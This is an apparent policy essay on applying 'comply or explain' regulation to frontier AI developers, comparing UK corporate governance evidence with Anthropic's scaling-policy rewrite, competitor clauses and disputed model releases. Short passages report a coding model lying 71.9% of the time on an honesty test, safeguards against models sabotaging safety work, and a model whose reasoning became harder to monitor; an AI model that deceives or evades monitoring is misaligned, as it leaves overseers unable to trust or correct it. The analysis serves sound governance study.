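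Karnofsky attributes this success to a target that was difficult but achievable. Most people understood the next level to require protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff who assessed the models knew that an unfavourable conclusion would badly damage the company. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that safeguards were on track, but he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements.

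Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had published a decision of the kind he was worried about. The company found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Anthropic also said that ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. This does not prove that the pressure biased the decision, but one would expect bias in subjective judgements with burdensome consequences.

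Still, the argument is strongest against letting a company judge itself. An outside evaluator with no stake in the release could apply the same threshold without the same pressure. Karnofsky agrees that society can't leave safety to the companies, and Anthropic's recommendations favour letting third parties decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate.

Some of the pressure also remains, because Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and that decision can trigger outside review or a delay. It has revised the threshold twice. Under the July wording, a model does not cross it if AI is greatly speeding up research but other factors are slowing progress by as much. Anthropic says it wants to identify the start of runaway acceleration, which has proved hard to define. That is a sensible reason, but the company is still adjusting a trigger for its own obligations.

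Karnofsky's second argument concerns what he calls a grey zone, where a developer can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot show that it is dangerous either. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical misuse was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused then would seem to be raising a false alarm, while its competitors would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

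This uncertainty is a serious problem for METR's escape clause, which assumes that a company will know when its work has become unsafe, but uncertainty is a weaker reason to go ahead. The old policy put the burden of uncertainty on Anthropic by requiring it to show that it had made the risk acceptable, and the public now bears more of that burden.

Karnofsky's third argument is that having to explain itself can restrain a company. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in 2025, it published a report on why it thought they were sufficient. Colleagues who later considered exempting a customer from a safety filter, or changing how the filters worked, often remarked that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He thinks this discourages changes that increase risk without ruling out any particular change.

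That is some of the most direct evidence that comply or explain can work inside a frontier developer, but it is an anecdote from someone who worked on the report, at a company with many employees who care about safety. Karnofsky accepts that such policies depend on employees like these. The same duty to explain would do little at a company where nobody minds writing a weak explanation, though he hopes that readers would compare it with better ones from other companies.

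### The case against it

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky's post that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He compared the policy to a website's promise never to share private messages, and said users would reasonably feel cheated if the owner used a right to amend the promise and then shared the messages. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

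One of them, Evan Hubinger, answered that he had been correcting a claim that the policy did not say when Anthropic would pause, which it very clearly did. He added that the case for such policies had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely. His reply defends the accuracy of what he said at the time, but someone deciding whether to trust Anthropic would have wanted to know what the company would do as well as what the policy said.

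Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. Habryka gives an example. When people told him that the US had to beat China to powerful AI, he would object that China could steal the models. They answered that theft must be preventable, since Anthropic had committed to preventing it. He thinks some of them chose worse strategies as a result.

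This testimony does not establish how many people were misled, but Anthropic's published wording gave them good reason to believe that the company had bound itself. Karnofsky himself says the company is responsible for that impression, and Williams and Freund say it failed to correct it.

Habryka agrees with Karnofsky about the engineering. He had long thought that no fast-moving AI company could protect its models from state-backed hackers, and had predicted that Anthropic would drop the requirement before it applied. If they are right, the original mistake was to promise that protection without checking whether it was achievable. An explanation then would have been much more useful than one in 2026.

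The old policy had some force. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through, and the work on jailbreaks shows that the policy changed what employees did. But Anthropic met the requirement it could manage and removed the one it couldn't before that requirement took effect. Outsiders most need a commitment when it has become hard to keep, and Anthropic dropped this one before that point.

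Williams and Freund started out critical and ended up mildly in favour. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, without waiting for its competitors. Their main worry about the rest of the industry is that it will copy the weaker commitments and skip the reports.

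### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's clause dates from April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says that it may adjust its own requirements, subject to four conditions. It must:

1. confirm rigorously that the risks in the world have actually changed;
2. publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
3. assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
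4. keep its safeguards more protective, presumably than those of the other developer.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on threats from advanced AI. OpenAI promises to tell the public, whereas METR's clause named only employees, the board and officials. But OpenAI does not have to say that its work has become unsafe. Under the third condition, it must instead conclude, by its own assessment, that the change makes little difference to the overall risk. A company under commercial pressure would find this much easier to write than the admission METR's clause called for.

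Google DeepMind added a looser provision in version 3.0 of its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company may justify releasing a model by how little risk the model adds to what competitors' models already create. The framework describes this assessment as holistic and specifies no method, so an outsider would struggle to show that Google DeepMind had applied the provision wrongly.

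Meta's framework has a similar effect without an escape clause. A model crosses its threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival has already released a model that can do the same thing, Meta's model does not cross the threshold, so Meta has no departure from its framework to announce.

All these provisions have a reasonable basis, because one company's safeguards do less good if attackers can use another company's model. But if every developer measures itself against the others, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues note that researchers have raised this concern, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

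### Disputed releases

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* has the most detailed list of alleged departures. It comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that made some of the accusations itself, so the companies' replies deserve attention.

xAI's framework of August 2025 set an unusually clear limit. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf than in one that only talks. If the framework did not exclude coding models, xAI invented a scope exclusion after seeing the result.

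The Google case is less certain. In February 2026 the company released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. When asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. Google later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

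A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. Even if so, Google may have done the tests it promised, but the public could not check because Google had not published them.

OpenAI's case is the only one of these in which accusers alleged a breach of SB 53. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first launch that the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said this classification required safeguards against the model itself behaving deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

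OpenAI called the wording of its framework ambiguous. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, though the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests.

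Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. Neither did Mowshowitz or Steven Adler, another critic whom Gallagher cites. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. That would have been easy, since SB 53 lets a developer amend its framework if it publishes a justification.

When Nolan asked, the California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the accusation remained unconfirmed in February 2026. The dispute still shows how much can depend on wording that the company wrote itself. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a release.

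In OpenAI's favor, it classified the model as High even though, according to its own documentation, it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. If a company can be fined after applying a cautious label but not after applying a careless one, companies will learn to be less cautious. Karnofsky's problem is the same, except that the consequence is a pause rather than a legal penalty.

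Companies can also keep their more demanding promises out of the document that the law enforces. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy and without binding safeguards. Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it handles legal requirements in other documents. OpenAI also has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for specific regulatory obligations. A company that drops a promise from its voluntary policy may therefore not have to justify the change to California.

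### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, tried to measure what twelve companies had committed to. They scored each company from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment) on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it for consistency.

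Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The Emirati company G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best commitment on every criterion would have scored 51%.

The four areas counted equally. The last column shows what a company could have scored by copying its peers.

| Area | What the researchers looked for | Median | Best of all peers |
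|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find known and unknown risks and work out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A stated limit on acceptable risk, with measurable thresholds | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | Specific safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Clear responsibility, independent challenge, audits and disclosure | 20% | 75% |

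The governance gap looks the easiest to close, because companies could adopt practices that already exist elsewhere in the industry. On risk analysis, even the best commitments were poor. Every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk it would accept. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

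Promises to pause were often vague. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were material and unjustifiable. OpenAI's framework gives the company's leadership the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for such decisions.

Some of the language had also weakened. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind made some of its thresholds less specific. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or just wanted more discretion.

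The scores measure only what a company wrote, so a company with good practices but a short document does badly, while one that breaks detailed promises can do well. The researchers did not judge whether a promised process would work. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still included the pause. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

The method also penalises flexible language by design, so the low scores can't show whether flexibility makes companies less safe. Stelling and colleagues accept that vague commitments may suit a company that is still learning how to manage these risks, but such commitments are much less useful to a regulator. If a company writes in its framework that it may consider pausing, an auditor can confirm that somebody considered it, but the company will have complied whatever it decided.

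## How well has comply or explain worked in corporate governance?

British companies follow their governance code far more often than they did in the 1990s, so comply or explain has helped to spread good practice. It has worked less well when companies depart from the code, because many explain their departures badly or not at all, and investors have pushed companies harder to comply than to explain. Of the obvious substitutes for investors in a regime for frontier AI, only regulators have the job of protecting outsiders.

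### How investors enforce a code

Suppose a board keeps its chair beyond the nine-year limit recommended in the FRC's code because it is still looking for a new chief executive. The listing rule requires it to disclose this departure from the code, and the reasons for it, in the annual report. Investors can then accept the explanation, press the board to change course, or sell their shares.

Investors can press a board by meeting it privately or by voting against a director. Legal 500's *Corporate Governance Key Updates* (2026) reports that Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, recommends in its 2026 UK guidelines voting against the re-election of the chair of an audit or remuneration committee that has too few members. Such a vote threatens the job of the chair, who can fix the problem.

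Investors who sell their shares put pressure on directors through the share price. Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts (2009), in *Applying 'Comply-or-Explain'*, set out the assumption that unjustified departures from a code will lower the price and that directors want to keep it high. They note that researchers often cite a 2002 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which investors said they would pay an average of 14% more for well-governed European and North American companies. Survey answers like these are weak evidence of how investors respond to actual annual reports.

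Under comply or explain, the people drafting a code don't have to foresee every company's circumstances, and nobody has to set up an enforcement agency, because investors have their own money to protect. But the system only works if investors read the explanations.

### More compliance, few good explanations

*Corporate Governance in the UK*, by Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005), is the most detailed early study. They followed 245 non-financial companies from the FTSE 350, an index of large British companies, between the end of 1998 and June 2004. For each year they checked whether each company had complied with eight provisions of the code then in force, such as having a separate chair and chief executive, and read its explanation if it had not.

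Average compliance with a provision rose from 76.7% to 91.4%. More than 90% of the companies departed from at least one provision in 1998, compared with 44% in 2004. The biggest change was in compliance with the code's recommendation to limit notice periods in directors' contracts to a year, which rose from 35% to 80%.

Companies gave no explanation for 17% of their departures from the code, although it required one. The researchers called an explanation specific if it contained checkable facts about the company. When the engineering group BBA had no senior independent director in 1998, it said that three non-executive directors had joined within the past year and that the board needed time to settle. Reuters, in the same position a year later, said only that it considered the appointment unnecessary at present. The researchers classed this as a general explanation, one that almost any company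 could give.

In the researchers' rough summary, two out of ten departures from a typical provision had no explanation, six had an unconvincing one and two had a genuine one. Companies did better on the provision about the senior independent director, where more than 40% of explanations were specific. The researchers considered even these figures optimistic, because they had not judged whether a specific reason made business sense.

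Companies also did not improve their explanations with practice. Most kept the same one until they switched to full compliance. Specific explanations became more common after 2001, but largely because companies with poor explanations were quicker to start complying. FM magazine's *Corporate governance improves slowly in the UK, research shows* reports a later survey by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, in which 73 companies had departed from the code two years running. Two-thirds of them had not changed their explanations. So much repetition suggests that few investors were asking questions, although an old explanation can still be a good one if nothing has changed.

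Faure-Grimaud and colleagues reasoned that flexibility is valuable when companies have good reasons to depart from a provision but harmful when they don't. They therefore compared how often companies gave specific explanations for departing from each provision with how often they gave none. For three provisions, companies more often gave none. Two of these, on the number and independence of non-executive directors, already had compliance rates of 98% and 95%, and the researchers thought little would be lost by making them compulsory. They added that a compulsory rule could still recognise well-defined exceptions and allow grace periods, for example when a director resigns unexpectedly.

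A regulator can therefore choose between comply or explain and a binding rule with exemptions separately for each norm in a code. A norm is a good candidate for a binding rule if nearly every AI developer already follows it and those that depart from it cannot say why. The regulator can use comply or explain for norms that developers often depart from for varied, checkable reasons.

### Britain and Germany

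Seidl and colleagues compared 129 British and 128 German companies, using compliance statements and annual reports published in 2006. They found 708 departures and sorted the explanations by type.

| | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that complied in full | 52% | 14% |
| Average departures per company | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Departures disclosed without a reason | Just under 15% | Almost 40% |
| Empty explanations | About 9% | About 9% |
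| Explanations based on the company's situation | About 50% | About 20% |

An explanation counted as empty if it had no content. The German photo company CeWe Color, for example, explained that it departed from a provision because it wanted to maintain its existing practice.

Seidl and colleagues' British figures look much better than those of Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, partly because the two teams counted differently. Seidl and colleagues found that almost 25% of British departures lacked a proper justification, but they did not count departures where the company merely described what it did instead. Including those would bring the figure to about 41%. Their British companies were also larger on average, and larger companies attract more scrutiny.

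Several things could explain the gap between the countries. The German code dated only from 2002, while British companies had had one since 1992. German law required companies to disclose departures from the code, but only the code itself recommended giving reasons. The German companies were smaller, and many had a dominant family or other large shareholder who could ask the board directly. In Britain, big financial institutions held shares in many companies and had the resources to monitor them. The comparison cannot separate these causes, but Seidl and colleagues concluded that comply or explain needs "powerful external monitors". They thought it significant that no other economic or social sector had adopted the approach.

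Some companies used explanations in a way the Cadbury Committee had not planned. They objected to the provision itself instead of claiming that their own circumstances were special. For example, British companies persistently kept their chairs on the committees that set directors' pay, and the code's drafters eventually agreed with them and changed the provision. An AI regulator could similarly learn that a test was out of date if several developers skipped it and gave the same technical reason.

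But companies can also object to the same provision because they share an interest in avoiding it. Many German companies opposed a provision under which directors would pay part of any claim on their negligence insurance. They complained that the code did not define a reasonable amount, but the directors who approved the objection also stood to save money. AI developers have a similar interest in avoiding tests that delay a launch.

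### Good explanations and good performance

If investors punished bad explanations, the shares of companies that gave them should already have been cheap. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues tested this by comparing two groups of companies. The first had complied in full or given specific reasons for departing from the code, and the second had departed from it with general reasons or none. The first group's shares returned 5% a year more. After adjustments for company size and the ratio of book value to market value, the gap was more than 12%.

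The researchers inferred that bad explanations were a sign of bad governance and that most investors had missed this. An investor who read the explanations could have made money, but the calculation did not control for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising. The researchers thought that momentum probably differed between the groups.

In *Essays in Corporate Finance*, a doctoral thesis with two chapters co-written with Bruno, Arcot (2007) found that companies that departed from the code for genuine reasons outperformed all others, including those that complied in full. Mechanical compliance did not always improve results. This is the strongest evidence that flexibility can be worth having, since a rule without exceptions would have forced the best performers to change.

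Arcot's study does not establish that good explanations, or well-chosen departures, make companies perform better. A capable board may both write a clear explanation and run a profitable business. Arcot checked for reverse causation and selection effects, but companies still chose whether to depart. The sample also came from companies in the FTSE 350 at the end of 2003, so it left out any that had collapsed or dropped out of the index before then.

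Arcot and Bruno (2018), in *Corporate Governance and Ownership*, found that companies with a dominant shareholder were more likely to depart from the code but did not perform worse. They interpret this to mean that a large shareholder already watches the managers, so a board designed for that purpose matters less. If so, some companies depart from the code because they have a better monitor than it provides, regardless of the explanation in their annual reports.

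The supermarket chain Morrisons shows what can happen when investors don't act on a bad explanation. It departed from six of the eight provisions in the 2005 study and explained the departures poorly or not at all. In 2004 it had no non-executive directors. Shareholders apparently did not object while it was doing well. After it took over a rival, Safeway, in 2004, it issued its first profit warning in 106 years, and three more followed quickly. By July 2005 its shares had fallen behind the FTSE 100 index by nearly 40% in a year. Under pressure from shareholders, it appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and several more by September.

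Faure-Grimaud and colleagues thought this pattern was common. Investors tended to intervene after bad results, and then demanded compliance rather than a better explanation. Late enforcement is expensive but tolerable for a supermarket. It would work poorly for an AI developer that skipped a biology test it should have run, because the mistake might be discovered only after it had caused harm.

### Companies that only claim to comply

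The FRC reviews a sample of annual reports each year. It found 73 companies that disclosed at least one departure in 2022, 63 in 2023 and 28 in 2024. In the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), which covered 100 randomly selected companies, the number was 25.

Much of this was ordinary compliance, although it looks like companies avoiding explanation. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) attributes that year's fall mainly to a provision that aligned executives' pension contributions with those of other staff. Companies had gradually replaced old contracts that broke it. By 2025 only three companies in the sample still had to explain a departure from that provision. Nine explained the composition of their audit committees, mostly because board changes had left temporary gaps, which the option to explain is meant to cover.

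Still, the FRC thinks that companies comply too readily. The FRC (2026) acknowledged, when it announced new guidance in March, that companies, investors and their advisers had come to regard departures with suspicion. As a result, companies declare full compliance even when another arrangement would serve their shareholders better, and fill their reports with standard phrases. Reddy's *Thinking Outside the Box* treats this as one of two kinds of box-ticking, the other being to follow the letter of a provision and ignore its spirit.

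In its reviews, the FRC found that several companies reported full compliance when they had clearly departed from one or more provisions. Investors could not have judged the reasons for these departures because they did not know about them. The guidance tells companies how to write better explanations and asks investors and voting advisers not to prefer strict compliance to governance that works.

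Investors may find that request hard to follow. In *From principles to prosperity*, published by Britain's Institute of Directors, a former member of the fund management firm Standard Life Investments argues that ownership has changed since Cadbury's time. Large index funds hold shares in thousands of companies and have few staff to talk to them. Such a fund can count departures from the code much more quickly than it can assess each one. The former member once supported comply or explain but now believes it is past its "sell-by date", since a company that departs from any of the code's 41 provisions risks angering shareholders and the press.

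The newest figures don't quite fit that pessimism, because companies have not stopped using the option to explain. The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), from November, shows that 39 of 100 companies departed from at least one provision. Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the review, reports that the FRC considers this broadly in line with a long-run average of about a third. But the FRC draws a new sample each year, and this was the first review under a revised code, so one increase does not prove that companies have become more willing to depart from it.

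The quality of explanations is harder to track than numbers, but the result is modest after more than thirty years of practice. FM magazine's *UK FRC* reports that in 2023 the FRC found departures with no explanation, and explanations that gave only a date for future compliance. The FRC (2025) said that explanations were increasingly clear and specific. A year later, nearly all departing companies named the provision they departed from, but the FRC called the quality of explanations inconsistent and said it still needed to improve.

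Comply or explain may be good enough for company boards. The FRC's *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) argued that, with compliance already high, stricter regulation would cost too much if it raised compliance by only four percentage points. The FRC worried more that a few notorious departures could undermine support for the whole system. A single departure by a frontier AI developer could do far worse damage, so a high average compliance rate would be much less reassuring.

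### Who could play the investors' part?

Shareholders are supposed to punish bad departures, but they might reward one if most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose the developer whose outside evaluator had a backlog was a listed company, and told its shareholders that it had released its model without the biology test because a rival had just launched. They might well approve, and the share price could rise, because an early launch brings in customers, the chance that this model helps someone build a weapon is probably small, and most of the victims would be strangers.

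Shareholders have some reason to prevent a disaster, because lawsuits, bans and lost customers could ruin the company afterwards. But shareholders cannot lose more than they invested, however many people the disaster harms. The same limit applies to a dominant shareholder who watches the managers closely. Annual reports also come too late for many decisions about AI. A company may keep the same chair for years, which gives investors time to object, while a developer can release a model in a day. Finally, a listing rule does not apply to a developer that stays private.

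Customers can refuse to buy a model, or write safety conditions into their contracts. Many large companies could consider these steps through their existing risk frameworks, which covered AI at 68 of the 100 companies in the FRC's latest sample. But a bank that buys a coding model will mostly worry about errors, outages and stolen data. It has little reason to pay more for a model that is less useful to terrorists, and some customers will prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. Customer pressure is most useful when a model endangers customers in much the same way as everyone else, for example by hacking into companies' systems.

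Employees know more than any outsider, and sooner. They can object before a release, resign or talk to officials, and a developer that depends on scarce researchers has to take them seriously. This can work, as in Holden Karnofsky's account of colleagues at Anthropic who hesitated to weaken a safeguard because they would have to explain it. But employees who own shares also gain from a successful launch. Legal protection for whistleblowers also helps less under comply or explain than it might seem. A company that honestly discloses a departure but gives a bad reason for it has not broken the rule, so an employee has no violation to report.

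Insurers come closest to investors in their motives, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. An insurer could read a developer's explanation before a release, then raise the premium, demand an outside test or refuse cover. This works only if the developer expects to pay for the harm it causes and needs insurance. The SAFE AI Act's proposal to make developers liable to third parties would help with the first condition. Even then, an insurer pays only up to the limit of its policy and has few past disasters to base a price on. Insurance would probably work better for frequent, moderate losses, such as those from hacking, than for a catastrophe larger than any policy could cover.

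Auditors could detect developers that claim to comply but don't. They can check whether a developer ran a test, whether it disclosed every departure and whether the facts in its explanation are true. Illinois will require such audits from 2028, but they will check developers against their own frameworks rather than an outside code. Unlike shareholders, auditors have no vote and no shares to sell, so a critical report will change little unless someone with power over the developer acts on it. Auditors also can't make it unlawful to depart from a code for a poor reason.

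This leaves the regulator, the only candidate whose job is to protect outsiders. It can demand evidence, compare developers' explanations and, if the law allows, impose a fine or stop a release. It could also repeat the investors' mistake and treat every departure as a failure. Developers would then run tests they know are useless, or read the rules so narrowly that they have no departure to report, as critics accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-5.3-Codex.

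Letting a regulator penalise weak explanations also brings comply or explain closer to the EU's arrangement. If the regulator could only publish its opinion of each explanation, the British design would remain, but it would again depend on customers, employees or investors to act on those opinions.

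## What makes an explanation for a departure adequate?

To explain a departure adequately, a developer must name the norm it departed from, give reasons specific to its own case, describe what it did instead and state when it will comply again. Guidance for listed companies already covers these requirements. When the norm is meant to prevent a catastrophe, the developer must also provide evidence that its alternative works at least as well, and that evidence must go to someone who understands it and can reject it.

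### Tests from corporate governance

The British listing rules require reasons, but a reason with very little content can satisfy them. A board could combine the jobs of chair and chief executive and explain that it thought this right for the company. The FRC conceded in 2012 that this would technically be a reason. Participants at two meetings the FRC held with investors and companies proposed a more demanding standard, under which a company should give the background and a convincing rationale, describe how it is dealing with any added risk while keeping to the code's broader principle, and state whether the departure is temporary and, if so, when it will end. It should also give enough detail for shareholders who cannot telephone the company.

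The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 9 April 2014 on the quality of corporate governance* (2014) also asks companies to describe how they decided to depart. This would matter at an AI developer because a decision by the safety team deserves more trust than one by the head of sales.

Academics have also tried to grade explanations. Shrives and Brennan (2015), in *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance*, assessed 646 explanations by large British companies on seven characteristics:

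- location, meaning how easily a reader can find the explanation in the annual report;
- comprehensiveness, which requires the number of the provision and a reason written for the occasion;
- originality, which they checked by running 32 explanations through plagiarism software;
- length, with 100 to 199 words as the ideal and fewer than 30 as too brief;
- complexity, which they measured by a readability score and the share of passive sentences;
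- specificity to the company;
- attestation, meaning whether the auditor raised any concern.

Most of these criteria measure presentation. A company could put 150 clear and original words in the right place and still be wrong about the facts. Only attestation involves anyone outside the company, and no auditor in the study raised a concern. Auditors had to review whether companies disclosed certain departures, but not whether the reasons were good. Presentation can still be revealing, because, as Shrives and Brennan point out, the passive voice lets directors report a departure without admitting that anyone chose it.

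They recommended that companies put their departures in a table, with columns for the provision, a summary of it, the reason for departing, how the alternative still ensures good governance, and whether the company intends to comply in future. They also criticised the FRC for asking when a company would return to compliance, since a company with a lasting good reason may never need to. The FRC published guidance on explanations in 2021 and updated it in March 2026. The current version accepts indefinite departures but encourages companies to explain what might make them reconsider.

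| | FRC, 2012 | European Commission, 2014 | Shrives and Brennan, 2015 | FRC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the provision | Already in the listing rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons specific to the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative measure | Steps to deal with added risk | Yes, if there is one | In their proposed table | Yes |
| How it serves the same aim | It keeps to the broader principle | It achieves the same objective, or contributes to good governance | In their proposed table | It upholds high standards of governance |
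| Return to compliance | Whether and when | When, if the departure is temporary | Whether, in their proposed table | When, or what would prompt a review |
| How the company decided | No | Yes | No | No |
| Independent check | Shareholders judge | Monitoring by national bodies | The auditor's report | Shareholders judge |

The FRC uses an explanation from the engine maker Rolls-Royce as its model. The code recommended that the chair of a pay committee should already have served on one for at least twelve months. Irene Dorner had been on the committee for only five months when she became its chair in January 2020. Rolls-Royce justified the appointment with facts that someone could check: her predecessor had left to concentrate on other commitments, and Dorner had attended six of the committee's meetings since joining the board and had once managed human resources for 55,000 unionised workers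 at HSBC. By contrast, one of the FRC's bad examples is a company that reported only that its non-executive directors had determined that the chair still led the board effectively.

The FRC also credits Rolls-Royce with considering the risks, but the company never names one. Readers have to infer that the risk was inexperience, though the omission matters little for a pay committee.

### What safety adds

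Investors could watch Dorner chair the committee and vote against her if she did it badly. A developer that skips a biology test can't rely on correction after the release, so it needs evidence beforehand that its substitute reduces the risk at least as much as the test would have. None of the governance tests for explanations requires such evidence. The Commission's recommendation even lets a company explain how its alternative contributes to good governance in general, rather than how it achieves the provision's aim.

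The developer should also state how its assessment could be wrong. Readers need to know, for example, if its staff tested the model only in English or had only four days to try to get past the model's safeguards. The FRC asks companies to list risks, but not to state how sure they are of their assessment.

A date for returning to compliance is useful but may come too late. If a developer promises an outside test by June and a customer gets dangerous instructions out of the model in April, the developer should not wait until June to act. Its explanation should therefore also name the events that would make it withdraw or restrict the model.

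Finally, someone has to be able to reject the explanation. In 2012 the FRC argued that shareholders should make that decision, and that regulators should support them rather than replace them. It also wanted explanations to be persuasive. This combination would work badly for biological risk, because a skilled writer can persuade a shareholder who knows no virology. Whoever judges the explanation needs the expertise to find the weak step in the argument, access to the evidence, and the power to stop or change the release.

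### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Operators in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil write them. They start with one overall claim and divide it into narrower claims until each is supported by evidence that somebody can examine.

A developer that wanted to release a model before its outside biology test might claim that an early release would not make a biological attack more likely than a later one. That claim could depend on four narrower ones: a filter blocks dangerous questions, only vetted customers have access, nobody can steal the model and remove the filter, and staff would notice misuse in time to stop it. The evidence for the filter might be a record of testers' attempts to get past it. In relying on that record, the developer would be assuming that the testers were about as skilled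 as real attackers.

A developer that writes down its assumptions also identifies the conditions under which the departure should end. If someone posts online a way to defeat the filter, the first claim fails, and so does the overall claim. The developer should then cut off access without waiting for the date it had set for the outside test.

The main weakness of a safety case is that its author usually wants to conclude that the model is safe. A developer can report the twenty tests that went well and leave out the one that didn't without writing anything false. A reader can guard against this by making the developer choose its tests before running them and hand over all the results, or by paying a separate team to argue that the model is dangerous.

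People can also assume the conclusion without meaning to deceive anyone. A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for thirty years.

Some judgements are easy to mistake for technical details. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI made the cautious choice to count the refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task. A developer that counted refusals as failures could report a much less capable model from the same transcripts. Martino Lena accepts that OpenAI's choice is defensible and that the company partly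 disclosed it, but objects that the company's report never identifies it as a choice.

More evidence will not settle every such question. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but it released the model, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. A good safety case should include a condition for stopping, as this one does, but outsiders can hold OpenAI to it only if they agree on how to measure the loss.

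### What developers file now

The gap analysis that the European Commission (2025) suggests to developers that have not signed the EU's code of practice should work well for identifying each provision a developer departs from and what it does instead. But in the passage of its guidelines on the gap analysis, the Commission does not ask developers to explain how they made their decisions, how uncertain they are or what would lead them to change their approach. Its written instructions to listed companies in 2014 on explaining departures were more detailed than those it gave AI developers in 2025.

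The AI Office can make up for this by asking developers for information, and in late August 2026 it sent them its first formal requests. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, these covered independent outside evaluations, among other subjects. A developer risks a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and the office can run its own tests if the answers are inadequate. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The office therefore has the power to reject a bad explanation and is acquiring the expertise to do so.

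The office may be lenient about outside tests at first. In its guidelines, the Commission promises to consider that the market for evaluators is still developing and that their methods may be inconsistent. A developer whose evaluator has a backlog could reasonably cite this, but the office should ask whether the developer tried other evaluators.

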